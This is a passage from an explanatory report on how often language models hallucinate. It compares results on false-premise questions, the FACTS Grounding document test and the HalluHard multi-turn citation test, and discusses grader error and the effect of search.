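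| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Spotting the false premise and answering correctly were partly separate abilities. Claude must have spotted the false premise but still answered wrongly on at least 32 of the 100 questions. Grok must have answered at least 11 correctly without pointing out the false premise. Claude's wrong answers may be less harmful to users than one would expect from its score, because a reply that questions the premise at least warns them.

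The test used deliberately misleading questions, all in English and from only four days. It shows that a chatbot with high accuracy on well-formed questions can be easy to mislead, but it doesn't measure how often users' own mistakes mislead chatbots.

### When the model already has the right document

A model can have the right source and still make unsupported claims. In the news audit, only 3.3% of errors came from misreading the right source, partly because each question asked for a single detail. Longer tasks give a model more chances to make mistakes. The legal research tools in the 2024 tests, for example, hallucinated even though they retrieved real documents.

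FACTS Grounding tests long answers based on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens, so models don't need to search. In December 2025, the best of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, although it was far ahead in the closed-book and search tests.

A response fails if it is evasive or makes even one unsupported claim, so a model can score 74.2% with far fewer than a quarter of its claims unsupported. For example, if every response made 20 claims and each claim had an independent 98.5% chance of being supported by the document, 74% of responses would pass (0.985 to the power of 20).

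The graders' mistakes also lower high scores. Correcting for their average error rates would raise 74.2% to about 90% and 69.0% to about 75%, if evasive answers are ignored. These corrections are very uncertain, for the reasons given in the discussion of automated graders.

Progress is hard to judge for the same reason. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. Scores were lower a year later, but Cheng and colleagues had replaced the graders and changed their instructions, so the drop doesn't show that models got worse.

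### Long conversations with search

Fan and colleagues combined several of these difficulties in HalluHard, a test of longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Another language model asks a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so each conversation has three. The model being tested has to cite sources for its factual claims.

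For everything except coding, a grader extracts claims from the replies, finds the cited sources and reads their full text where possible, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, has the wrong details or doesn't support the claim. For coding, a whole reply counts as a hallucination if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist. The table gives hallucination rates without search and then with it:

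| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search lowered both models' average hallucination rates, but slightly raised GPT-5.2's rate for law and Claude's for coding. The rates are much higher than in tests of short questions, partly because a true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination. Without search, a model has to cite the supporting paper or guideline from memory, so the improvement reflects better citations as well as better facts.

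For research papers, Fan and colleagues reported bad references and unsupported content separately. With search, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Subtracting these from the overall rates gives the share of claims that cited a real source correctly but misreported its content. That share halved for Claude, from 45.4% to 22.6%, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2, from 47.2% to 46.2%. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement therefore came from citing sources that exist.

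One likely reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from their search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model could find a paper's title and abstract but not check the details. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias, which are easier to read in full. If this explains the gap, Claude's lower rate is partly due to its use of easier sources.

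The grader seems fairly reliable on this kind of material. It agreed with two postgraduate students' joint verdict on content 87.9% of the time, across about 120 claims from ten replies about research. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The sample was small and covered one subject, and checking it took the students about ten hours.

Hallucinations became more common in later replies about law, research and medicine. The models' input included their earlier replies, and they sometimes repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply appeared again later. In coding, the rate fell as the conversation went on, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower, such as how to fix one function. In the other subjects, the follow-up questions may also have differed in difficulty from the opening ones, so repeated mistakes may explain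 only part of the rise.
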